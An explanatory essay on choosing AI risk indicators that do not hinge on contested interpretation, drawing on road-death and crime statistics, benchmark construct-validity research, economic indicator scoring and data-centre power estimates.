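# Choosing AI risk indicators that do not depend on contested interpretation

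## What an AI risk indicator is and where people disagree about it

An AI risk indicator is a quantity or event that someone tracks to learn about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Candidates include the electricity that data centres use, the share of firms that report using AI, and the number of people who lose money to fraudsters using cloned voices. Governments, research institutes and AI companies publish such figures. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is cite them in their arguments, but usually neither side changes its view much.

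Some of the disagreement about AI risk indicators is stubbornness, but a good part of it comes from how people make and read the figures. An indicator can be a single event, such as the first time an AI system does a particular thing. More often it is a series, which is the same quantity measured repeatedly by the same rule so that values from different years are comparable. People usually use a series to learn about something nobody can observe directly, such as "capability" or "safety", which social scientists call a construct. The operational definition is the rule for what to count or measure, and how.

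Risk is a construct even on its plainest definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. We can count harms that have already happened, but we have to infer how probable a harm is.

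### Road deaths as an example

Road safety is a less heated example of how this works. A car hits a cyclist, the cyclist dies, and a year later a minister announces that the country's roads have become safer. That announcement depends on three steps: deciding what counts as a road death, recording the deaths that fit, and drawing a conclusion about risk from the total.

The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV gives the international definition of a road death as a death within thirty days of a crash on a public road, caused by that crash and involving at least one moving vehicle, excluding suicides. This leaves out a pedestrian who dies after tripping over a parked bicycle, a driver who dies after a collision in a private car park, and a passenger who dies of crash injuries after six weeks in hospital.

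The thirty-day limit for counting road deaths does not correspond to any medical change in an injured person. When a member of the British Parliament asked what the limit was based on, a transport minister replied that it came from the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic, that most European countries adhered to it, and that his department had no plans to lengthen it (Hansard, 1995). His reply does not justify the limit medically, but it is a good reason for a counting rule, because a doctor who thinks thirty days is far too short will still classify each death the same way as everybody else.

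Road death totals are hard to compare when countries use different counting rules. France used to stop counting after seven days, while Spain and Portugal once counted only people who died at the scene, so a victim who died in the ambulance was included in France's total but not in Spain's. When a country with such a rule moves to thirty days, its total jumps even though its roads are no more dangerous. Statisticians call this a break in series, a change of rule after which old and new values are no longer comparable. Small differences in wording also need care. Eurostat's *People killed in road accidents* (2023) includes deaths within 30 days from the date of the accident, while Statistics Netherlands' *Traffic death* excludes people who die after 29 days. The two match if the day of the crash is day one, and otherwise they are a day apart. The United States and Canada register only crashes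 that involve a motor vehicle, so their figures leave out a cyclist who dies after hitting a kerb.

Differences in recording can also distort comparisons. According to SWOV, the Dutch police fail to register about 15% of road deaths, compared with an estimated 1 to 2% in the European Union. SWOV attributes the higher Dutch figure to an unusually thorough method of finding the deaths that the police missed, and to the many Dutch crashes that involve a lone cyclist and no officer at the scene. It also doubts that every other country knows how many deaths it misses. A high error rate can therefore result from a more thorough search for errors. Similarly, a country or company may appear to have more AI incidents than its neighbours because it keeps better records.

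Two offices that count road deaths honestly can also reach different totals. According to WHO (2019), the United Nations' health agency, police data follow the thirty-day rule, whereas death certificates have no time limit. Counts of injuries are less reliable still, because injuries are easier to overlook than deaths and must be graded by severity. The European Commission concluded from a somewhat older study that European countries register around 70% of serious road injuries, while SWOV estimates that the Dutch police register about 30%. The Netherlands also sets the threshold for "serious" one grade lower on the medical scale than the common European definition. SWOV therefore considers international comparisons of deaths fairly reliable and comparisons of serious injuries not very reliable.

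Better procedures can fix all of these differences between recorders, at least in principle. In a document of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2003), the WHO proposes getting states to adopt the agreed definition and giving local data collectors standard forms. This work is dull and takes decades, but a better rule does make recorders agree more often.

People can disagree at the third step even when the total is exactly right. SWOV notes that comparing the safety of two countries also requires their population, road length, number of vehicles and kilometres travelled, and that countries estimate the kilometres by different methods. OECD's *Road accidents* offers plain counts as well as deaths per million inhabitants and per million vehicles. Different measures can rank the same countries differently. Suppose two countries each have 500 deaths and 50 billion kilometres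 of driving, but one has 10 million inhabitants and the other has 5 million. Both have 10 deaths per billion kilometres, but the larger country has 50 deaths per million inhabitants and the smaller has 100. A road engineer will probably want the rate per kilometre, and a public-health official the rate per inhabitant.

Changes over time are no easier to interpret. If deaths fall by a tenth, the roads may have improved, but people may also have driven less because fuel became expensive, or surgeons may have kept more of the injured alive past day thirty. Deaths may even have fallen because the danger rose, if traffic became so frightening that parents stopped letting their children cycle to school. A counting rule can't determine which explanation is right. That takes further evidence and an account of how traffic kills people, and reasonable people can disagree about that account.

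Defining road risk as deaths per billion kilometres would not settle this dispute, because it only makes "risk" the name of a ratio. A parent who keeps a child off the road is asking whether the road is dangerous, and the definition leaves that question open. People can therefore disagree at all three steps, and a rule can settle the disagreement at the first two but only hide it at the third.

### Why this matters for AI

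People disagree about the third step far more for AI than for roads, and the first two steps are also done much less well.

Bengio and colleagues report that their contributors disagree about how quickly AI systems will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate. They present four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, and consider all of them plausible. In the first, progress stalls, as it did for the speed of passenger aircraft around 1960. AI systems quickly complete some tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of human help. In the second, progress slows, and in the third it continues at its current rapid pace. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and can replace a remote worker. The review relies on evidence published before December 2025, which matters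 especially when judging the stall scenario. The four scenarios differ enough to support a wide range of opinions about the danger.

More evidence on harm could narrow the range of opinion. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks. For example, fraud and abuse with AI-generated images and voices are documented harms, but most of the evidence comes from databases of individual incidents. These databases miss cases because people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey of over 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% of whom reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Unlike a count of incidents, the survey gives a rate, though it leaves out victims who never found out.

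For other risks, there is no counting rule. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes Bengio and colleagues as saying that evidence is lacking on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timeframe of emerging risks. They judge that current systems lack the capabilities needed for the gravest scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. There are no past cases of this scenario from which to calculate a frequency.

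Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, would call much of this uncertainty rather than risk. They use "risk" when we can assess how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and "uncertainty" when we cannot reliably estimate one or both. In their cybercrime example, we may know that advanced AI systems can help with certain cyber tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks across an economy will become.

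Under these conditions, it matters a great deal who accepts an indicator. Suppose a group of worried researchers publishes a yearly "danger score", based on a panel of experts' ratings of the newest AI models, and the score rises by half. The researchers may have learned something, but a sceptic who never trusted the panel has learned only that the panel is more worried than before. Even if the score is correct, it cannot inform him, and he will carry on as before. Sceptics would create the same problem if they published an index of how much AI "really" contributes to the economy, based on their own judgement of what is real. Both numbers depend on a contested interpretation, which is a judgement that is needed to produce or read the number and on which people with different views of AI risk would disagree.

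Numbers free of such judgements will not make everyone agree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They give an example from the spread of AI through the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, while research on the Danish labour market found minimal effects through early 2024. People who expect a rapid transformation cite the first number as a sign that the barriers are low. People who expect a slow one answer that signing up is very different from reorganising a business. The Danish result fits a slow transformation and the early years of a fast one equally well, since firms may invest before the gains appear.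 Both camps can accept the figures and disagree only at the third step, where each can see what the other is assuming, which is much better than disagreeing about whether the panel was biased.

### Progress, adoption and harm

Some AI risk indicators track progress, meaning what AI systems can do or the chips, power and money that go into building them. Others track how widely AI is used. For example, Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures that put the share of firms using AI at 8.7% in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025. Others track harm that has already occurred, such as money lost to fraud.

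Capability, adoption and harm are too loosely linked for a measure of one to stand in for another. According to Bengio and colleagues, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need a further three to five years for approval, integration and training. Harm can come before wide adoption, since a few fraudsters with a good voice-cloning tool can do a lot of damage while most firms have yet to adopt any AI.

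Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest does, and a lagging indicator changes after it. In road safety, average speed is a leading indicator and deaths are a lagging one. The labels are relative, since AI adoption lags behind AI progress but may lead some kinds of harm. Leading indicators are more useful for prevention, but calling something a leading indicator assumes that it predicts a later outcome, which people may dispute. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI systems speed up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Someone who thinks that hardware or data will hold progress back regardless would not expect this measure to predict such gains. Lagging indicators need less theory, but they arrive late. Waiting for them is tolerable with fraud but could be ruinous with a pandemic that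 someone started with an AI system's help. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Bengio et al. and Sarma et al. both want governments to watch concrete indicators, but their suggestions show how hard it is to avoid relying on judgement. Bengio et al. propose tracking, among other things, the emergence of "qualitatively new capabilities", and two people who disagree about AI will surely disagree about which capabilities qualify. Sarma et al. suggest that planners who assume a long timeline should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Applying that threshold requires a rule for dividing research into parts and another for what "substantially" means, and AI companies hold the most informative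 data.

It is hard to find an indicator that opponents would record alike and that also shows much about AI risk. A sceptic and a pessimist could read the same electricity meter at a data centre and write down the same figure, but power use is only distantly connected to harm, and each would rely on their own theory to link the two.

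## Direct measurements and proxies

Whether an indicator is a direct measurement or a proxy depends on the claim it is used to support. For example, if an electricity meter shows that a data centre draws 100 megawatts, the reading is a direct measurement for a claim about the data centre's power use. For a claim that the AI systems inside have become more capable, the same reading is only a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of another that is believed to change with it.

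Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes energy consumption as both a direct and an indirect measurement. It is direct when engineers read the energy used from a calibrated instrument, and indirect when researchers treat that energy as a proxy for how much computation a company put into training a model. Anyone with access to a neural network can read the exact value of every weight (a number that training adjusts) and still have little idea what the network can do. Perrier regards this as one of the difficulties of interpretability research, which tries to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

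Even billions of exact, direct measurements can be useless for the question at hand. A proxy can be very useful if we know how it is linked to what we care about and whether that link has changed.

### When the link changes

The simplest model of a proxy is y = k·x, where y is the quantity we observe, x is the quantity we want to know, and k is the ratio between them. In the Dutch road statistics, y is the number of deaths the police register, x is the number of people who actually die, and k is about 0.85, since the police miss about 15% of deaths.

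If k stays at 0.85, the police total is always too low, but a 10% fall in registered deaths still means a 10% fall in actual deaths. We could read the trend correctly without knowing k, as long as we knew that it hadn't changed.

When k changes, the growth factor of y equals the growth factor of k times the growth factor of x. If y rises by 50% while k rises by 25%, then x has grown by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, or 20%. Subtracting the percentages gives 25%, which is close, but the error becomes serious when the changes are large. If y triples while k doubles, x has risen by 50%, but subtraction gives 100%.

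A proxy can also understate growth when its relationship to the quantity it stands for changes. Suppose a data centre's power draw rises by 50% while better chips cut the energy per computation by a quarter. The number of computations per second then doubles (1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2), but someone using power as a proxy for computation would see an increase of only 50%.

More than one link separates power from danger, because computation has to turn into capability and capability into harm. The uncertainties in these links multiply. If two links may each have strengthened or weakened by up to 20%, a 50% rise in y is compatible with anything from a 4% to a 134% rise in x. With three such links, x may have fallen by 13% or nearly tripled. Two people can therefore accept the same power figures and hold very different views of the danger without either making an arithmetic mistake.

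This arithmetic also assumes that percentages of x are meaningful. They are for energy, training time and number of parameters, which Perrier classes as ratio scales because they have a true zero. A leaderboard only ranks models, so it doesn't show how much better one is than another. A capability score from a statistical model usually has an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius. A system that moves from 100 to 150 on such a scale has not become 50% more capable, just as a day at 20 degrees is not twice as warm as a day at 10.

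### Recorded violence in England and Wales

The police count of violent crime in England and Wales is a good example of a changing k because it can be compared with a survey. Every year, interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit households and ask people aged 16 and over which crimes they have suffered in the past twelve months, whether or not the police recorded them.

The survey and police figures for violence moved in opposite directions. According to a 2022 article by the Office for National Statistics, the survey estimate of violent incidents fell by 72%, from 4.5 million in 1995 to 1.2 million in the year ending March 2020. Meanwhile, the number of violent offences recorded by police rose from 2013 and reached 2.1 million in the year ending March 2022, the highest figure since a new national recording standard began in 2002. About a third of those offences were stalking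 and harassment, which the survey's violence estimate does not include, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. Even so, a politician could have cited official statistics to claim either that violence was at a record high or that it had fallen by almost three-quarters.

Most of the explanation is that police recorded crimes more completely over time. In a 2024 comparison of the two series, ONS cites inspectors who checked what share of the crimes police should have recorded they did record. For violent crime, the share rose from 67% in 2014 to 90% in 2021. This increased k by about 34%, so the recorded total would have risen by about a third even if the same number of violent crimes had come to police attention in both years.

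ONS also tracks k with a measure it calls the divergence ratio. For the offences that both series cover, its statisticians divide the police count by the survey's estimate of incidents that victims say the police knew about. The ratio should be 1 if the police record everything. Between 2004 and 2013, police figures fell faster than the survey's and the ratio gradually declined, which ONS takes as a sign that officers were following the counting rules less and less closely. The ratio then rose, passing 1 in the year ending March 2017. With violence excluded, the two series show similar trends, which suggests that the change in recording mainly affected violence.

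For violence alone, the ratio stood at 2.64 in the year ending March 2024. This cannot be a recording rate, because the police can't record 264% of the crimes they know about. The survey must have a k of its own, and ONS describes several reasons why it is low:

- Interviewers for the main survey do not speak to children under 16. Adding an estimate of violence against children brings the ratio down from 2.64 to 2.01.
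- Victims of domestic violence often do not tell an interviewer. In the year ending March 2023, the face-to-face questions produced an estimate of 72,000 victims, while a section that people fill in privately produced 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force.
- Statisticians cap the number of incidents they count for any one victim. Without the cap, the estimate for the year ending March 2024 rises from 1.1 million violent incidents to 2.0 million, with a margin of error that runs from 1.1 to 3.0 million.

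Without the cap, a few people who suffer very many assaults could change the estimate substantially depending on whether they were in the sample. ONS therefore accepts a total that is too low in exchange for a steadier trend. In the model's terms, the cap makes k smaller but more stable.

After adjustments for all three problems, the violence ratio is 0.51 for the year ending March 2016 and 1.01 for the year ending March 2020. ONS presents this as consistent with the inspectors' findings. Both measures rose, but the ratio roughly doubled in four years, while the inspectors' recording rate rose by a third in seven. The uncapped estimates are volatile, which may account for much of the gap. It's safe to conclude that k rose a lot, but it would be rash to divide the police figures by either estimate and treat the result as the true trend.

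The recorded total directly measures only how many offences the police record. In its bulletin for the year ending June 2026, ONS calls these figures better indicators of police activity than of crime trends. It still prefers police data for homicide, where the victim can't answer a survey and few cases go unrecorded. It also prefers police data for robbery, although changes in recording practices can affect those figures too. Recorded robbery rose by 10% in that year, mainly because officers had become better at recording robberies of businesses, while robbery of personal property fell by 7%. Counts of AI incidents can also change with recording practices, and there is usually no survey of victims to check them against.

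### How to test a proxy

The crime statisticians could check their figures by asking victims. No such check exists for "reasoning" or "harmlessness", because nobody can observe these except through another test. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality and intelligence, and Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* is a founding work on it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the construct it is said to reflect. Researchers have to argue for it from several kinds of indirect evidence, because they have no direct observation to compare the measure with.

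Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI systems should approach measurement as social scientists do. Social scientists have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as ideology and democracy, and AI researchers who want to measure "reasoning" or "stereotyping" face much the same problem. Wallach and colleagues separate the many meanings people attach to a word from an explicit definition of it. They also separate that definition from the instruments used to apply it, such as instructions for human raters, automatic classifiers and scoring rules, which then produce the measurements.

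Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers might define it by particular patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and count how often those patterns occur in a model's answers. A disabled reader may object that the list should include calling disabled people "inspirational". That is a dispute about the concept, and people without technical training can join it. An auditor may instead find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, which is a dispute about the instrument. AI researchers often build the instrument without first defining the concept, so nobody can tell which kind of dispute they are having. Wallach and colleagues cite two widely used tests of stereotyping in which paid raters had to decide for themselves what a stereotype is, including whether a factually true generalisation counts as one.

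People who reject a definition can still test whether an instrument fits it. They can look for convergent evidence, which means that different measures of the same construct agree. If human raters and a classifier look for the same demeaning patterns, their counts should be close. Another test is for discriminant evidence, which means that measures of different constructs diverge. The count of demeaning text should not merely follow the amount of hostile text. A measure should also match what people already know about the construct. If demeaning answers are a common source of user complaints, answers with high counts should attract more complaints.

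Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the first two tests on a large scale. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring AI models on them. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models, and checked whether the rest ranked the models in similar orders. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, rankings on "knowledge" and "reasoning" tests matched each other about as well as rankings within each group did, so the two labels may not refer to different abilities.

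The scoring method also mattered more than it should. For a subset of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two rankings would match from whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared an answer format. Format had about twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified benchmarks only by whether another language model graded them, the effect of the concept disappeared. Two proxies may therefore agree because they were built the same way. Campbell and Fiske warned of this problem in psychology in 1959 and proposed measuring several traits by several methods to reveal the effect of the method.

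BBQ is a test of social bias, but its scores may also reflect reasoning ability. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. As models get better at reasoning, their BBQ accuracy may rise, and readers may mistake this for a drop in prejudice. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

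These results do not show that most safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several parts that need not correlate, and that they assigned the shared labels themselves because the original documentation was often vague. The capability tests may also correlate because a general ability helps with all of them, and the analysis does not control for that ability. The method can also support a test's validity. Benchmarks of over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, were clearly separate from benchmarks of refusal, as their designers had intended.

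Few benchmark designers supply evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the papers offered a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Some weaknesses are easy to miss. For example, Bean and colleagues note that a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

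Any measure that depends on human classification can also be tested by how often the classifiers agree. Whether a definition is "contested" is a matter of judgement, and Bean and colleagues had a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice to measure agreement among their experts. They used a version of kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from guessing. For a question with q possible answers, it is the observed agreement minus 1/q, divided by 1 − 1/q, so it rises from 0 when agreement is no better than guessing to 1 when it is perfect. The average was 0.524, which on a yes-or-no question corresponds to two reviewers giving the same answer for about 76% of papers. That is enough agreement to support the broad finding that validity evidence is scarce, but not enough to draw conclusions from differences of a few percentage points.

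Even high agreement would not have shown that the raters were right. Agreement between independent raters shows that they apply a rule in the same way, but the rule may pick out the wrong thing, and raters with the same training can share the same mistake.

All of these tests can also go out of date, because they check a proxy at one point in time and a series runs for years. A benchmark may rank today's models correctly while its k gradually rises. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models performed significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems had entered the training data. Part of the rise in GSM8K scores over time was thus a rise in k, and anyone who treated the scores as a direct measure of mathematical skill would have overestimated the progress.

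The remedy is to repeat the comparison at intervals, as British statisticians do with the divergence ratio. New problems can serve the same purpose as the crime survey, provided that whatever distorted the old ones has not also affected them. Otherwise the two series will drift together, and the ratio between them will look stable even though both are distorted.

### Doesn't all measurement depend on theory?

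A philosopher of science could object that all measurement depends on theory, so a meter reading and an expert's danger score differ at most in degree. On this view, people who favour "direct" measurements have merely stopped noticing their assumptions.

Even measuring electrical power depends on theory. A power meter registers small signals from voltage and current sensors, combines them and displays a figure in megawatts. To trust that figure, we need a theory of electricity, a model of how the sensors respond, and a chain of calibrations that leads back to standard units. Perrier describes accounts of measurement on which this is normal. On these accounts, measuring means assigning a value to a quantity within a model of the measuring process, and we should distinguish what the instrument indicates from the outcome we infer from it. A benchmark score is an indication, and "capability"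 is an outcome we infer from it.

The objection does not show that all theory causes the same trouble for an AI risk indicator, because a theory can be shared by people who disagree about the risk. The sceptic and the pessimist both accept the account of how a power meter works. That account comes from outside the AI debate, and neither would have to revise it after changing their mind about the danger. If they suspect a meter is faulty, they can ask an electrician to check it, whatever the electrician thinks about AI. But they do disagree about how much capability a company gets from an extra megawatt.

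Every indicator rests on some theory, so a sensible standard is that both sides share that theory. A shared theory can still be wrong, just as two people who trust the same badly calibrated meter will agree on a wrong number. Both sides are protected against such errors because many people with no stake in AI have tested the same theory and the same type of instrument. Whether anyone can choose what to measure without a theory of risk is a separate dispute.

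The line between shared and disputed theory can also move, and a single figure may depend on both. A meter at the gate of a data centre records the power used by the cooling system, the lights and any servers that stream films, as well as by the servers that train AI models. Both sides will accept the reading as the site's total power use. Working out how much of that power is used for AI requires deciding how to divide the cooling and whether a film recommendation counts as AI. People who accept the meter reading may well disagree about those decisions, particularly if a tax or a licence depends on them. Extra meters inside the building and an agreed list of uses can settle most of that disagreement, but they won't help determine how much capability each megawatt produces.

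## Criteria for choosing a series

Dozens of published series could be used to track AI risk, and all of them have defects. Economists who wanted early warning of recessions had the same problem. In *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, Moore and Shiskin (1967) scored 122 American economic series out of 100 and published their scoring rules. Their system is a precedent for choosing AI indicators, although much of it doesn't work for AI.

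### How economists scored recession indicators

A business cycle is an expansion of the economy followed by a contraction, and economists call the turning points peaks and troughs. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute, began publishing lists of indicators in 1938, when Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns described an ideal indicator. It would cover at least fifty years and change direction a fixed three or six months before each peak and trough, and at no other time. They found no such series, and neither did Moore (1950) in *Criteria for Selecting Indicators*.

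The 1967 system therefore gives partial credit under six headings. The last column of the table shows the scores for one series, the new orders that American makers of durable goods such as cars and machinery received between 1920 and 1965.

| Criterion | Weight | What earns a high score | Durable-goods orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | Broad coverage of an activity that matters in theories of the business cycle | 75 |
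| Statistical adequacy | 20% | Sound collection, good coverage, a long record without breaks | 72 |
| Conformity | 20% | Rises in past expansions and falls in past contractions | 88 |
| Timing | 20% | Turning points that consistently lead, match or lag those of the economy | 84 |
| Currency | 10% | Prompt publication | 80 |
| Smoothness | 10% | Few changes of direction that mean nothing | 60 |

The rules behind these scores are in the book's appendix, *Instructions for Assigning Scores to Indicators*. For statistical adequacy, the orders series got 20 out of 20 points because manufacturers reported specifically for the statistics. It got 15 out of 20 for using a random sample of firms rather than a full count, and 10 out of 10 for covering whole months. A full description of the method added 5 points, and 45 years of data added 18, at 2 points for every five years. The series lost 6 of the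 10 points for comparability because of breaks in 1928 and 1938. It lost another 15 because nobody had published the size of its errors or later revisions.

The conformity score depends on the probability that a series would match the business cycle as well as it did by chance. Once its usual lead is allowed for, the orders series rose in all nine expansions and fell in all nine contractions. If each match is as likely as heads on a fair coin toss, the probability P of eighteen in a row is (1/2)^18, or about four in a million. The formula 300 × (0.2 − P) gives the maximum of 60 points. Moore had admitted that the coin-tossing assumptions were questionable and used the results only as rough ratings.

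The orders series also turned twice when the economy didn't, in 1951 and 1952. With 20 turning points of the economy on record, the formula 80 × (0.25 − 2/20) gives 12 points out of 20 for avoiding false alarms. The series also got 10 out of 10 for having no lapses since 1948 and 6 out of 10 for the size of its swings, which brings its conformity score to 88.

The series typically turned eight months before a peak and two months before a trough. Its leads before peaks had a standard deviation of 10.1 months, so it got no points for regularity at peaks. That seems fair, since a warning is hard to plan around when its lead varies that much.

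The orders series got 80 points for currency because an advance figure came out before the 20th of the following month. It missed the other 20 points because there was no weekly figure. It got 60 for smoothness because analysts had to compare figures three months apart for the underlying movement to outweigh the noise. The final score is 0.2 × (75 + 72 + 88 + 84) + 0.1 × (80 + 60), or about 78. This is a good result, as the average was 62 and only four series reached 80.

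Economic significance was the hardest criterion to score. Moore and Shiskin considered it indispensable, but economists had no agreed theory of business cycles, and Tjalling Koopmans had already criticized the institute for measuring cycles without one. After trying several schemes, Moore and Shiskin gave a score of 75 to every series with broad coverage and 50 to every narrow one. They preferred breadth because total retail sales would probably remain informative even if shoppers deserted department stores, while department store sales alone would not.

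In the book's *Introduction and Summary*, they call the scoring "admittedly arbitrary in many respects". They also recognised that explicit scores may only move the judgement to an earlier stage, where people are less likely to notice it. But a reader who thinks timing deserves twice the weight can recalculate the scores, which would be impossible if a committee announced only its choices. They didn't treat the scores as final, and left some high-scoring series off their list because those series added little to the others.

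### What carries over to AI

Statistical adequacy and the preference for breadth apply to AI almost unchanged. A count of one chatbot's users has the same weakness as department-store sales, because people may switch to another chatbot. Currency probably matters more for AI than for the economy, since a survey that takes a year to appear describes systems that many people have stopped using. Smoothness is a weaker requirement because few people are looking for turning points in AI, but readers still need to know whether a change from one period to the next is larger than the noise.

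Conformity and timing, which account for 40% of the weight, cannot be scored for AI risk indicators because there are no agreed dates for when the danger from AI rose and fell. The AI winters, two collapses in research funding in the twentieth century, do not provide such dates because funding does not measure danger.

Even after the first such cycle, the record will be too short to judge a series. A series has a one-in-four chance of tracking one expansion and one contraction perfectly by luck. Its score for that record would be 300 × (0.2 − 0.25), which is below zero, so it would get no points. A longer record with the same failure rate is much more convincing. By Moore's calculation, a series has a 19% chance of failing at most once in five phases by luck, but only a 0.6% chance of failing at most four times in twenty.

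Many AI series also rise almost continuously. Data-centre power, the number of chatbot users and the number of newspaper articles about AI have all grown for years, so each will seem to track anything else that is growing, including the danger from AI if it is growing. Moore rejected any series that didn't fall in most contractions as well as rise in most expansions, because a strong upward trend could otherwise be mistaken for a good record. His rule would probably eliminate most AI series.

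Losing these two criteria is serious because they are the ones that expose a useless series. As a test, Moore and Shiskin scored a series they had made from a table of random numbers. Using four different starting dates, they gave it zero for conformity every time and zero for timing three times. But it scored 60 for smoothness, the same as durable-goods orders. If a reputable office had published the random series promptly and described its method well, only the comparison with past cycles would have shown that it was useless.

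### Criteria that AI adds

Without a track record, people have little reason to trust a series unless they trust how someone produces it. Most of the criteria that AI adds are therefore about the publisher and the method:

- People who disagree about AI risk would record the same value. This is testable in advance: give a sceptic and a pessimist the same raw evidence, ask each to work out the figure separately, and compare the answers.
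- The publisher fixes the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise anyone who dislikes a figure can suspect that the publisher chose the definition to produce it.
- The publisher has little stake in the result. A company that sells AI systems benefits from high figures for capability and low figures for harm, and a group that campaigns against AI may benefit from high figures for harm.
- The series has no ceiling nearby. A percentage score on a fixed test stops at 100, and the line then goes flat whether or not AI systems are still improving.
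- The series is hard to game, even for people who know that others are watching it.
- Someone will still publish it in five years. A series that ends after two years never builds up the record needed to test it against events.

Resistance to gaming is the hardest of these criteria to judge in advance. The problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. A popular later version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

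The proxy model y = k·x shows why this happens. Someone rewarded for a higher y can increase either x, the thing that matters, or the ratio k, and increasing k is often easier. A school judged on exam results can teach better or discourage weak pupils from sitting the exam. An AI company judged on a bias test can build a less biased model or train the model on questions very like those in the test.

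Goodhart's law affects some series more than others, because it requires someone who benefits from moving the figure and can do so with less effort or money than the benefit is worth. Before adopting a series, it helps to ask who would want to change it and what their easiest method would be. It is easy to write a policy that nobody follows, but anyone is unlikely to build a power station just to change a statistic.

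*Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an index that scores AI developers on how far the people affected by their systems can influence them. The index gives credit only for practices that are observable, verifiable and consequential. A practice is observable if the original document is public, which excludes press releases and anything behind a paywall, and verifiable if the document has a date and a permanent address. It is consequential if it gives someone authority, imposes a procedure or records a change. A feedback form doesn't count, but a public consultation does if the company publishes what it did with the replies.

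Opponents are more likely to record the same value when an indicator is observable and verifiable, because both can open the same document. They may still disagree about whether it deserves full or partial credit, so Mushkani has a sample coded twice and reports how well the two codings agree. The index also has a good way of keeping its rules fixed: each release uses a frozen codebook, and the change log separates rule changes from changes in the evidence.

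The test of consequence makes gaming harder by excluding empty gestures, but Mushkani concedes that a company could still publish documents without following them. An action can also pass the test without being relevant to danger, and the index is not presented as a measure of risk. A company could consult the public carefully and publish every reply while building something very dangerous.

Missing documents are another problem. In the first results, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 on the indicators with evidence, which were only about 40% of the total. AIPI also has a lower score that counts every missing item as 0 and an upper score that counts each one as 1. If the gaps were spread evenly, OpenAI's lower score would be about 0.13 and its upper score about 0.73. Two people could agree about every document and still give very different scores if one assumed that unpublished practices did not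 exist and the other assumed that they were excellent.

### Data-centre power as a worked example

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates the power capacity of large data centres. The November edition of its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first with 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, second with 946. The figures are for "IT power", the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, and exclude power for cooling. According to Epoch AI, actual consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

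Most of the estimates start with the cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a good guide to how much power its chips can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps. Researchers find a site through news reports, permits and satellite images, and then count the cooling units around the buildings. They estimate each unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then multiply by the number of units and divide by an overhead factor to account for heat from lighting and power supplies.

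One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 megawatts, so the estimate from above was within about 1% of the permit figure.

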